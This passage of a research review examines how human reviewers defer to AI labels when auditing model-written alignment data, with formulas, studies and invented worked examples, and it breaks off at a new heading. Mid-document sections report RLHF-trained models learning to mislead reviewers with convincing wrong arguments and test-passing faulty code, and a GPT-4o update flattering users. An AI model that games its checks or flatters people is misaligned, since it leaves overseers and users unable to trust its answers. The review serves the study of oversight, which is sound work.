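The best evidence that people often do better by deferring comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone, and people working with the AI. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

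Combining people with AI gave worse results than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two (g = −0.54), but better results than either alone when people were better (g = 0.46). In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI did so 73% of the time, and the two together managed 69%. On bird photographs, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, people alone scored 81% and the combination scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

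Most of those experiments used older predictive systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code experiments on generative AI, and found a similar pattern. Across 420 papers, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI alone. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

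These averages support deference when the goal is to get the most answers right, but they don't measure how many of the AI's errors people caught.

### Is following good advice a bias?

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, proposed a formula for what goes wrong when people rely on an AI:

belief in an answer ∝ (support from the evidence)^α × (support from the AI's prediction)^β × (prior belief)^γ

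For a rational person, all three exponents are 1. Anchoring bias means β is above 1, so the AI's prediction counts for more than it should.

The researchers asked crowdworkers to predict whether students would pass a course, using facts such as study hours and past failures. The workers also saw an AI's prediction. The researchers said the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases on which it was. In the first experiment, they reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions across the 36 test cases, so the predictions the workers saw were right only 58.3% of the time.

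The 47 participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% when they had 25 seconds. More time evidently helped when they knew enough to spot the mistake. On the other 28 cases, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, although it was wrong on seven of them.

A second experiment, with 479 participants, used an AI that lacked three of the facts people could see. Overall accuracy was similar, at 61.9% for people alone, 60% for the AI, and between 61% and 61.9% for the four groups that worked with it. But when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people alone were right 61.8% of the time, while the groups that saw its prediction were right between 36% and 44% of the time. The best of these groups had extra time and a notice that the AI was unsure.

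In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, an essay about these experiments, Collins (2025) objects to the word "bias". The participants had heard that the AI was 85% accurate and had seen it perform that well in practice. Collins argues that they reasonably treated its predictions as strong evidence, and that the researchers had misled them about its quality.

If an AI is right 85% of the time, the odds that its prediction is correct are about 5.7 to 1. A person who is right 62% of the time has odds of about 1.6 to 1 on her own answer. Under Rastogi and colleagues' formula, she should usually side with the AI when the two disagree, even if β is exactly 1, meaning she gives the AI no extra weight. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't prove that anyone gave the AI too much weight.

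Collins goes further and argues that people more often anchor too little. He reanalysed data from an earlier study in which people could adjust a model's forecasts, and found that in one group their changes made the forecasts worse. He also points out that the AI groups did better than unaided people on the cases where the AI was right. He says that Rastogi and colleagues overlooked this, which is true of their list of hypotheses but not of their mathematics, where they say that anchoring helps when the AI is correct. They write the accuracy of a person with an AI in a form equivalent to this:

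accuracy = (share of cases the AI gets right) × (agreement when it is right) + (share it gets wrong) × (disagreement when it is wrong)

If an AI is right 88% of the time, a reviewer who always agrees with it is also right 88% of the time. But an audit depends on reviewers disagreeing when the AI is wrong, which this reviewer never does.

Collins's argument is sound for someone who wants correct answers and has good evidence that the AI is accurate. An auditor usually lacks that evidence, so a reviewer who defers because she believes the model is accurate assumes what the audit is supposed to test. If she has seen the model do well on other principles, her trust may be rational, but it may still lead her to miss the model's misreading of this one.

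### A weaker reviewer can still be a useful auditor

Suppose that 60 of the 500 audited items have wrong labels, so the model is 88% accurate. A reviewer working alone rejects 70% of the wrong labels and 15% of the right ones. She is right on about 83% of the items, so if the developer replaced the model's labels with hers, the number of wrong labels would rise from 60 to 84.

She has nevertheless found 42 of the model's 60 errors. Most of her 108 objections are mistaken, so someone has to read them all. But if the model has misread the principle, the 42 errors will have something in common, such as a hedged answer to a settled question. The developer can use her objections as evidence without adding her labels to the training data. This removes most of the case for deference in an audit, because the only harm her mistakes do is to take up a reader's time.

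A reviewer's independent judgment helps the developer only if she rejects wrong labels at a higher rate than right ones. This is much easier than being more accurate than the model, though she might not manage it on a subject far beyond her expertise.

### How much deference hides

The loss is easy to calculate in a simple model of the reviewer. Let

- e be the share of the model's labels that are wrong,
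- s be the chance that an independent reviewer rejects a wrong label,
- f be the chance that she rejects a right one, and
- a be the adoption share, the share of items on which she takes over the model's label without forming a separate judgment.

An independent reviewer rejects es + (1 − e)f of all labels. A reviewer who adopts the share a does this only on the remaining items, so

rejection rate = (1 − a) × [es + (1 − e)f]

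With e = .12, s = .7 and f = .05, values that describe a more careful reviewer than the one above, the invented audit of 500 items would come out as follows.

| | Independent (a = 0) | Adopts 60% (a = .6) | Always agrees (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels rejected, out of 60 | 42 | 17 | 0 |
| Right labels rejected, out of 440 | 22 | 9 | 0 |
| Rejection rate | 12.8% | 5.1% | 0% |

The developer sees only the last row. A rejection rate of 5.1% makes the data set look good, and reading the objections wouldn't correct that impression, because about two thirds of them are sound in each of the first two columns.

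A careful developer might do worse by trying to allow for reviewers' mistakes. If she knows s and f, she can rearrange the formula for an independent reviewer to estimate the model's error rate:

e = (rejection rate − f) / (s − f)

For the independent review, this gives (.128 − .05) / .65 = .12, the model's true error rate. For the reviewer who adopts 60% of the labels, it gives (.051 − .05) / .65, or about .002. The developer would conclude that the model mislabels 1 item in 500, when it actually mislabels 60 in 500.

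### Recovering the adoption share from two groups

A developer can estimate the adoption share by having one group of reviewers judge items blind and a similar group judge the same items with the labels on the screen. In the second group, reviewers agree on every item they adopt and, on the rest, as often as the blind group does. It follows that

a = (agreement when shown − agreement when blind) / (1 − agreement when blind)

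In the table, agreement is 87.2% for the independent reviewer and 94.9% for the one who adopts 60%, and the formula returns .6.

Economists use the same formula to study persuasion, such as how much watching Fox News makes people vote Republican. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) defines the persuasion rate as the share of people who act after receiving a message, among those who would not have acted without it. In an audit, the formula therefore measures the share of would-be objections that disappear when the reviewer sees the label. It doesn't measure whether she also stopped thinking about items on which she would have agreed anyway.

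Jun and Lee have to assume that the message never dissuades anyone who would have acted without it. In an audit, this means that seeing the model's label never leads a reviewer to reject a label she would have accepted blind. A sceptical reviewer might do that, and even a few such cases matter because, in the example, reviewers working blind would accept about seven labels for every one they rejected. If seeing the label turned only 1% of those acceptances into rejections, the formula would give about .53 instead of .6.

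The experiment on tagging quotations gives a rough estimate of a. Annotators' overlap with GPT-4's tags rose from 40% to between 81% and 87% once they could see the tags, which puts a between (.81 − .40) / .60 = .68 and (.87 − .40) / .60 = .78.

These figures are for majorities of five annotators, not for single reviewers. Putting Schroeder and colleagues' stricter thresholds into the same formula gives .42 to .54 for agreement by four of the five and .22 to .33 for all five. In the earlier illustration, where a majority magnifies a moderate influence on each person (from 45% to 70%), the individual share is only .45.

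Experts may adopt much less. Gu and colleagues' terrorism researchers had 60% adoption and 55% unaided agreement, which implies an adoption share of at most about .11. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that a developer should measure the share for her own reviewers instead of relying on a figure from another study.

### Adding reviewers

If five reviewers work independently and each catches 70% of wrong labels, a majority vote catches 84%, assuming their mistakes are unrelated. With an adoption share of .6, each reviewer catches only .4 × .7 = 28% of wrong labels, and a majority of five catches 14%. With fifteen reviewers, the figure falls to about 3%. Adding reviewers makes the vote worse because each one is more likely to accept a wrong label than to catch it.

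A developer could instead investigate every item that at least one reviewer objects to. With five reviewers at 28% each, this would catch 81% of the wrong labels, nearly as many as the independent majority. But the calculation assumes that each reviewer adopts the model's label independently of the others. If all five adopt it on the same 60% of the wrong labels, no voting rule can catch more than the other 40%. Reviewers who see the same persuasive rationale probably fall in between.

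### Where this calculation is too simple

The calculation assumes that reviewers adopt right and wrong labels equally often. In practice they probably defer most on hard items, where the model is probably also wrong most often. Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment fits this, since participants rejected about half or more of the errors they had the knowledge to spot but few of the other predictions.

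If the adoption share is .6 overall but .9 on wrong labels, reviewers would catch only 7% of the wrong labels, or about four of the 60, compared with 28% if the share were .6 for every label. The comparison between two groups would give an adoption share of .78, which understates the share on wrong labels because it mixes lost objections to wrong labels with lost objections to right ones. To learn how often reviewers adopt wrong labels, a developer needs items whose labels she already knows are wrong.

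The model also assumes that when a reviewer thinks for herself, the label on the screen has no effect on her. A rationale can change how she reads the response, which would lower s. A critique can raise s, as when Saunders and colleagues' labelers found more hidden flaws with AI help. A single value of a covers all of these effects, so it is best to treat it as a summary of how much disagreement was lost, not of how the reviewer reached her judgment. Collins makes a similar point about Rastogi and colleagues' data, in which someone who adjusts too little from the AI's answer looks the same as someone who defers until she sees a reason not to.

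### Correcting an LLM judge with anchored labels

Deferential reviews can also distort a check that seems purely statistical. Developers often have an LLM judge grade far more responses than people could read, then report the share it marks as good. This raw score is usually wrong because the judge makes mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects it using the judge's error rates and a formula that Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978.

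The correction needs the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good responses that it marks as good, and its specificity, the share of bad responses that it marks as bad. Lee and colleagues use an example with a sensitivity of .9 and a specificity of .7. If half the responses are truly good, the judge marks 90% of that half as good and, by mistake, 30% of the other half:

raw score = .50 × .9 + .50 × .3 = .60

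The formula works backwards from the raw score to the true share:

corrected score = (raw score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (.60 + .70 − 1) / (.90 + .70 − 1) = .50

To learn the two rates, the developer has people label a sample of responses, called a calibration set, and compares their labels with the judge's. Lee and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth. If the reviewers saw the judge's verdicts first and adopted many of them, the judge will appear to make fewer mistakes than it does. Suppose that it now seems to have a sensitivity of .97 and a specificity of .90. Then

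corrected score = (.60 + .90 − 1) / (.97 + .90 − 1) = .57

If reviewers adopted the judge's verdict in about 70% of cases and were right whenever they judged for themselves, that would be enough to produce these rates. The formula converts the judge's score into the score the reviewers would have given, and they mostly repeated the judge's verdicts. The result of .57 is therefore the share of responses they would call good, and the correction has removed less than a third of the error.

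Deference keeps the corrected score near the judge's raw score, whether the raw score is too high or too low. With these error rates, it is too high when fewer than 75% of the responses are good and too low when more are. If 88% were good, the judge would report about 83%, and reviewers with an adoption share of .7 would raise the corrected figure to only 84%.

Labelling more responses won't help if the reviewers still see the verdicts. Lee and colleagues' confidence interval for the corrected score narrows as the calibration set grows, but in the first example it would narrow around .57.

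Statistical warning signs may fail too. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking a judge's quality before trusting a corrected score, using Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

When J is small, the correction divides by a number near zero and becomes unstable. The judge in the example has a J of .60, but with the anchored labels it appears to have .87, so checking J would make the developer more confident in a judge she has measured badly. Fiedler also tests an alternative, PPI++, which starts from the human labels and adjusts them using the judge's scores. It works better with weak judges, but on anchored labels it would start from .57 and couldn't correct them.

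Reusing one set of blind labels for several models saves money, but Fiedler shows that it is risky. On biology questions, one judge had a J of .09 when grading answers from Gemma 3 and .38 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5. In the harder of his two test subjects, reusing one calibration for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The judge's error rates have to be estimated from human labels on the same kind of responses it is grading.

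Auditors may also gain less from the judge than its low cost would lead them to expect. In a conference poster on their method, Lee and colleagues compare the corrected score with an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. They tested several judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers. None was yet accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise than the human-only estimate, though stronger judges came closer.

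## Do audits of alignment data that a model wrote for itself stay independent?

An audit probably loses some independence if reviewers see the model's labels and developers then train the next model on the data those reviewers approved. Researchers have measured several parts of this process separately, but none of their experiments followed one data set through repeated rounds of audit and training.

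### Who checked the data in Constitutional AI

By 2022, developers were using models to write alignment data. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. People supplied short lists of principles and a few worked examples. A model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour, criticised its own answers according to a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote them. A second model, trained on the rewritten answers, produced pairs of responses, and a feedback model chose the less harmful response in each pair. These choices helped train a preference model to score responses, and the last stage of training rewarded the assistant for high scores.

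| Material | Amount | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared for harmlessness, used in training | 182,831 | A model |
| Pairs compared for helpfulness, used in training | 135,296 | People |
| Test questions with a known better response | 438 | The researchers, who wrote the answer key |
| Responses from finished models, compared in conversation | 10,274 for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness | Crowdworkers |

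The crowdworkers talked with two models at once and chose the better response at each turn. They saw no labels or rationales from the training data, so their judgments were independent of the model that had labelled it. But they judged how finished assistants behaved, and good behavior doesn't establish that the 182,831 labels followed the principles. The 438 questions came closer to an audit because they tested whether a model's choices matched the researchers' own answers. The researchers wrote these questions for the test, though, rather than drawing them from the training data.

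The researchers also read some of the critiques and thought they were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated, and that the rewritten answers were still generally less harmful than the originals. They report this as an impression, without a count.

When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing a response, its reasoning typically committed it to one response, and it ended up almost certain of its choice. The researchers got better results by limiting its probabilities to between 40% and 60% before training. A labeller like this would mark very few of its own labels as doubtful, so a process that sends only doubtful labels to reviewers would send them very few.

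Anthropic's earlier data show how a fault in labels can pass into a model. Crowdworkers who were asked simply to pick the more harmless response often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", and Bai and colleagues suspect that the assistant trained on those choices became increasingly evasive. For the new tests, they told crowdworkers to prefer the more thoughtful of two equally harmless responses. Judged this way, the older assistant's harmlessness score fell in the later stages of training. The earlier crowdworkers had no model labels to follow. They rewarded evasiveness because their instruction allowed it, so independent review would not have fixed the problem without a clearer instruction.

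### People who see only the disagreements

In some newer methods, people see fewer individual items. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) proposes writing a detailed definition of each content category and having a panel of language models label conversations by these definitions, with the panel's consensus as the reference label. The method reduced disagreement between the models by a factor of up to 57. People write the definitions and examine the cases on which the models still disagree, most of which turned out to be ambiguous under the definitions.

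That is a sensible way to find ambiguous wording, but like routing by confidence, it would miss a misreading that all the models share. Different models can share a reading. For example, Llama's tags for the New York quotations were closer to GPT-4's than to the unaided crowd's.

*Open Character Training* (2025) is a method for giving an assistant a chosen personality. After a first round of training, the model generates 12,000 transcripts in which it reflects on itself or talks with itself, then trains on them. Some of these transcripts restate its constitution in its own words. If the model has misread a principle, it could therefore restate the principle wrongly and train on the error. An auditor could check for this by comparing the restatements with the constitution, which would be quicker than reviewing thousands of labels.

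### "Always hedge" over two rounds of training

In the invented audit, the misreading could survive from one model to the next as follows.

| What happens | What researchers have measured | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the principle as "always hedge" and labels items accordingly | Models given the same principles often apply them differently | That a model would keep to one misreading across a whole data set |
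| Reviewers see the labels and accept most of the wrong ones | People accept many wrong suggestions in annotation, fact-checking and medicine | That they accept wrong alignment labels as often |
| The approved data train the next model or judge | Models learn from faulty preference labels, and the usual accuracy score can hide the damage | That deferential audits have let such faults through |
| The next audit finds more agreement | People can keep an AI's errors after its help ends, and training on approval may make wrong answers more convincing | That these effects raise agreement from one audit to the next |

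*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) studied short lists of principles meant to summarise a set of human preferences. Given the same list, different models often disagreed about which response it favoured, and a list that worked with one model didn't reliably work with another. A developer who has checked how one model applies a principle therefore can't assume that its successor will apply it the same way.

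Suppose that 12% of the 10,000 labels are wrong, as in the earlier calculations, and that reviewers with an adoption share of .6 reject 17 of the 60 wrong labels among their 500 items. If the developer corrects only those 17 before training, 1,183 wrong labels remain in the training data.

Wrong preference labels may be hard to notice after training, because they can have little effect on a reward model's accuracy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models (also called preference models) of two sizes on Anthropic's published preference data, after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some pairs. With 10% of pairs swapped at random, the share of pairs that the smaller model ranked correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the gap between its scores for better and worse responses was shrinking, and it halved once about 16% of labels were wrong. In the larger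 model, the gap halved at about 33%. Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. The model trained with half the pairs swapped did no better than a random pick, although the scores it gave to its picks kept rising as it had more responses to choose from.

Unlike random swaps, a misread principle favours a particular kind of answer. In the invented data, all the wrong labels favour hedging. Most labels on settled questions could be wrong even though only 12% are wrong overall, and a model trained on them might learn to hedge on settled questions in general. If the developer then tested the new judge on held-back labels from the same audit, those labels would contain the same misreading and the judge would score well, much as GPT-4 scored better against labels from people who had seen its tags.

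Suppose that by the second audit, reviewers have come to share some of the model's interpretation, so that a reviewer who judges for herself rejects 50% of wrong labels instead of 70%. Suppose also that more polished rationales have raised the adoption share from .6 to .7. The number of wrong labels is unchanged. By the earlier formula, agreement rises from 94.9% to 96.9%, while the number of wrong labels that reviewers reject falls from 17 to 9. A developer who tracks only agreement would probably conclude that the new model is better.

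### Reviewers who keep the AI's errors

Some experimental evidence supports the assumption that reviewers adopt a model's interpretation. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to classify images of invented tissue samples as positive or negative by whether most cells were dark or light. Some participants also saw the recommendation of a supposed AI. In the first phase of the first two experiments, the AI was wrong about all ten images with 40% dark and 60% light cells, and right about the other 50.

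In the first experiment, with 169 students, the assisted group misclassified an average of 2.21 of those ten images, compared with 0.69 for the unassisted group. The next two experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, had a second phase in which some or all participants worked without the AI. The table gives the share of the 40/60 images that each group got wrong.

| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
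|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: with the AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second experiment: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third experiment: with the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third experiment: alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |

Participants knew the rule, and those who had never seen the AI's advice applied it with few mistakes. Those who had worked with the AI kept making its error after the researchers told them the AI was turned off. They also carried the error over to five images in the unassisted phase that had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so the rule gave no answer. In the third experiment, people who had worked with the AI classified an average of 3.72 of these five images in the direction of its error, compared with 2.65 for those who had not yet seen it.

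Vicente and Matute suggest that participants either needed time to start paying full attention again or had learned a new rule from the AI. The second explanation fits the ambiguous images better and is more worrying for an audit. In the third experiment, 80.7% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations, so noticing some errors didn't protect everyone from learning others.

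A reviewer who has spent weeks approving the model's labels might therefore keep approving hedged answers after the developer hides the labels. Her review would look independent, but she would be partly applying the model's standard. If a developer used such reviewers as the blind group when estimating the adoption share, the estimate would be too low. In the earlier example, the blind reviewers agreed with the model on 87.2% of items and the share was .6. If they had learned enough of the model's standard to agree on 91%, the same formula would give about .43.

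The third experiment also covered the opposite order, in which people classified 40 images alone before the AI started advising them. Their error rate on the crucial images rose from 7% to 37% with the advice. A batch of independent work at the start of a project is thus poor protection for later work done with AI advice.

The experiments tested simple colour judgments made in one sitting, so they can't show whether the effect lasts for days. Participants also varied widely, and a minority who followed the AI almost every time may account for much of the average effect. Reviewers of the Moon item might recover faster because they already know that the Moon causes tides, but a principle about certainty leaves more room for interpretation than a count of cells. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with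 biased AI systems become more biased themselves in a range of tasks, so the effect isn't limited to invented tissue samples.

Warning participants that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes reduced the effect in later experiments by Vicente and Matute (2026), reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. In one experiment, warned participants followed the AI's error on 15% to 19% of the affected images, depending on whether it was a false alarm or a missed case, compared with 24% to 35% for unwarned participants. The warned group also made fewer of the same errors after the AI's help ended. But when the researchers added a group that worked without AI throughout, warned participants still made more errors than that group.

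Participants who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, but they still followed it on 29% of the images it got wrong. This suggests that a warning isn't enough because people can know roughly how often a model errs without recognising its errors.

### Reasons for a choice that nobody made

A developer might ask reviewers to write a reason for every label, partly to make sure they have formed their own judgment. Wu tested how well such reasons show this. Fifty people chose the better of two AI responses and then explained the choice on a separate page. In four trials per person, that page showed the rejected response under a heading that labeled it as the participant's choice.

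Participants failed to report 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none of theirs. One participant chose a response explaining that people associated Lucifer with the planet Venus. The next page instead showed a response that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information". The reasons participants wrote after unnoticed swaps were similar to other reasons in length and writing time.

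Real review software wouldn't swap the answers, and participants couldn't compare the two responses when they wrote their reasons. The study still shows that people can write a plausible reason for a verdict they didn't reach. A reviewer who accepts "complies" and adds "acknowledges other factors" may have judged the response herself, or she may have accepted the model's label and then found a reason for it.

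Using another model as the auditor would bring different problems. When Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the response they had rejected, nine of them corrected the mistake nearly every time. But when the message stated a model's choice correctly and pressed it to change, the typical model gave in 91.4% of the time. A model auditor might also give in to another model's confident rationale, though Wu didn't test that.

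### Training on people's approval

Reviewers react to the model's rationales, but if their approvals also feed into training, the model may learn to write rationales that reviewers are more likely to approve.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and training pushes the model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes a model's wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, the model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs.

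The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge answers to questions and 10 students with Python experience to judge programs. Reviewers had three minutes per answer and ten per program, and earned more for correct judgments. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The table shows the share of wrong outputs they accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

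| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after training, although the share of correct outputs barely rose. Less effort doesn't explain the change, since reviewers used the full three minutes on the questions before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training.

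Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent. One argument began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Si and colleagues' participants had caught ChatGPT's errors mainly by noticing such contradictions. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence more convincing. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the reviewers wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model misled people far less often.

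### A dispute about the evidence

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since raised a serious challenge to the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They reran part of the training with the original code and found that the code cut off the passages after a few hundred words. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right.

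They then gave both models the full text and switched to a newer language model. Its accuracy on the questions rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas accuracy had not improved in the original experiment. They tried this in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human reviewers. They would be "somewhat surprised" if the flaws explained most of the effect in the programming setting, although about a third of the problems there were also cut short.

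*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long sources. They stand by their claim that the model learned to mislead people without anyone intending it, but accept that where to draw that line is debatable.

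Wen and colleagues' experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It is still useful for the narrower case in which the reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is right. A deferential audit may resemble that case, because a reviewer who approves a label without checking it against the principle relies mostly on how the rationale sounds, much like a reward model that wasn't given the passage. Even here the result may be fragile. When the critics restored the shortened texts to full length but kept the newer model, its accuracy stayed near chance without falling, and nobody tested whether its arguments misled people.

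Critics and original researchers agree that rewarding human approval can give a model an incentive to mislead, and the critics say this has happened in deployed products trained on users' feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model extremely flattering. When a user said they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet", it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which patterns in preference data skew the reward and, in turn, the model's behaviour. Users rating a chatbot differ from paid reviewers checking labels, but both can reward an answer for the impression it makes.

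### How approval selects persuasive rationales

A model's rationales can become harder to check even if the model isn't aiming to mislead anyone. The hedged Moon response had one rationale that was easy to check and one that was hard. If the 60 wrong labels in the sample have 30 rationales of each kind, and reviewers reject 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, then 6 easy rationales and 24 hard ones pass review.

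Rationales with hard-to-catch errors made up half of the wrong ones before the audit and 80% afterwards. If the developer trains the next model on what reviewers approved, most of the mistaken rationales in its training data will be the kind that reviewers miss. RLHF would select for these errors more strongly, because the model would try many rationales and training would reinforce the ones that won approval.

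This effect occurs only if the developer trains on the rationales or on auditors' approvals of them. Training only on questions and responses avoids it, but the wrong labels would still determine which responses the model learns from.

### Reviewers who might resist

The loop could be much weaker in practice than in the invented example, because alignment reviewers may have advantages that most of these participants lacked, such as a clear written principle to work from, items they can check, or good knowledge of the subject.

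Expertise is the best-supported protection against anchoring, with evidence from very experienced radiologists and terrorism researchers. Items that reviewers can check should also help, as quoted evidence helped Jain and colleagues' raters. Reviewers can look up the answers to many of the questions on which hedging would be wrong.

The evidence that a clear principle helps is more mixed. Vicente and Matute's participants had a clear rule and still made the AI's error about a third of the time, and Beck and colleagues' participants mostly missed errors that broke the rules shown on their screens. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* found that human annotators followed detailed definitions less faithfully than language models did. The annotators used intuition instead of the written rules and gave items one label where several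 applied. Careful training might correct this, but a longer document alone probably wouldn't.

Reviewers may also agree with a principle without having thought about it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that most people will endorse an abstract principle such as "be helpful". It suggests checking whether people equally endorse logically equivalent wordings, such as "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". Before the audit, a developer could ask reviewers whether a needless caveat breaks the hedging principle. Those who say no would probably accept the Moon label with or without the model's influence.

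The loop can also break after training, when people use the finished model. Bai and colleagues noticed that over-trained versions of their assistant were too harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts. They rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction, and the responses seemed to improve. People would also notice an assistant that hedged about the Moon, even without seeing the labels. This check works best against crude misreadings. A model that is slightly too cautious about medication doses could pass many casual tests. Even obvious faults can reach users, as the flattery in the GPT-4o update did.

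No reviewers in these experiments audited labels that a model had written for its own alignment training, so the strength of the loop in that setting is unknown. A developer could measure it by planting a misreading like "always hedge" in a small model's principles and putting two copies of the model through two rounds of audit and training. Dependent reviewers would audit the labels for one copy, and independent reviewers who are new to the data would audit the labels for the other. Comparing the two copies on settled questions would show how much of the misreading each kind of audit had let through.

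## How can a review be arranged so that the human judges first, and how can its independence be tested?

A developer can have reviewers record a label before they see the model's. This protects an audit only if the developer uses that first label, because people who judge well on their own often abandon a good answer after seeing a bad one from an AI.

### Judging first and seeing the model's answer afterwards

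In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases. For each case, participants read seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw a supposed AI's assessment, which was always "high" or "low". It fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

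One group saw the AI's assessment first and chose to confirm or modify it, then gave their own judgment with the assessment off the screen. The other group did these steps in the opposite order. The table shows the share who were right about the third case.

| Step | Group that judged first | Group that saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Giving their own judgment, with the AI's assessment off the screen | 66% | 37% |
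| Confirming or modifying the AI's assessment | 43% | 34% |

People who judged first were 66% accurate on their own. After they saw the AI's wrong assessment, their accuracy fell to 43%, which was no longer significantly better than the other group's 34%.

Only 25 of the 150 participants ended up with the AI's verdict, so *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* overstates the result when it cites this experiment as evidence of blind agreement. Most people who were wrong had chosen "medium", including 32 of the 74 who had judged first. A reviewer of the Moon item might similarly change her answer from "violates" to "unsure", and a developer who counts only firm objections would then miss her objection.

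Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 people, nine cases, plainer witness statements and a scale from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong about three of the cases. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who judged first gave an average guilt rating of 18, compared with 28 for people who had already seen the AI's assessment. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. But when participants confirmed or modified the AI's assessments, about 30% of each group were right on all three cases. The researchers deliberately made the cases easy to test whether an AI could mislead people who could have found the answer themselves.

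Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they accept advice, one of which was judging first. They showed 199 crowdworkers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others either answered first and could then update their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

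| What participants had | Found the right ingredient, all meals | Found it when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion after answering, waiting or clicking | 57% | 27% |

The obstacles more than tripled people's accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong without lowering their average accuracy, but people working without the AI still did far better on those cases. The 27% figure combines all three obstacles, and the researchers found no significant differences among them, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait.

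Participants rated the screens with obstacles as more complex, and the more they liked and trusted a screen, the worse they tended to do on the AI's errors. A developer who lets reviewers choose their favourite software may therefore get the version in which reviewers miss the most errors. Buçinca and colleagues also report that the obstacles helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. This difference was clearest when they counted both choices, the ingredient to remove and its replacement. Both groups improved about equally at finding the right ingredient to remove.

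Both experiments suggest that judging first helps, but that the benefit can disappear when people revise their judgments. An audit should save the first label permanently and calculate agreement from it. Reviewers can look at the model's label and rationale afterwards if the software stores any change separately.

### Criteria from people, matching by the model

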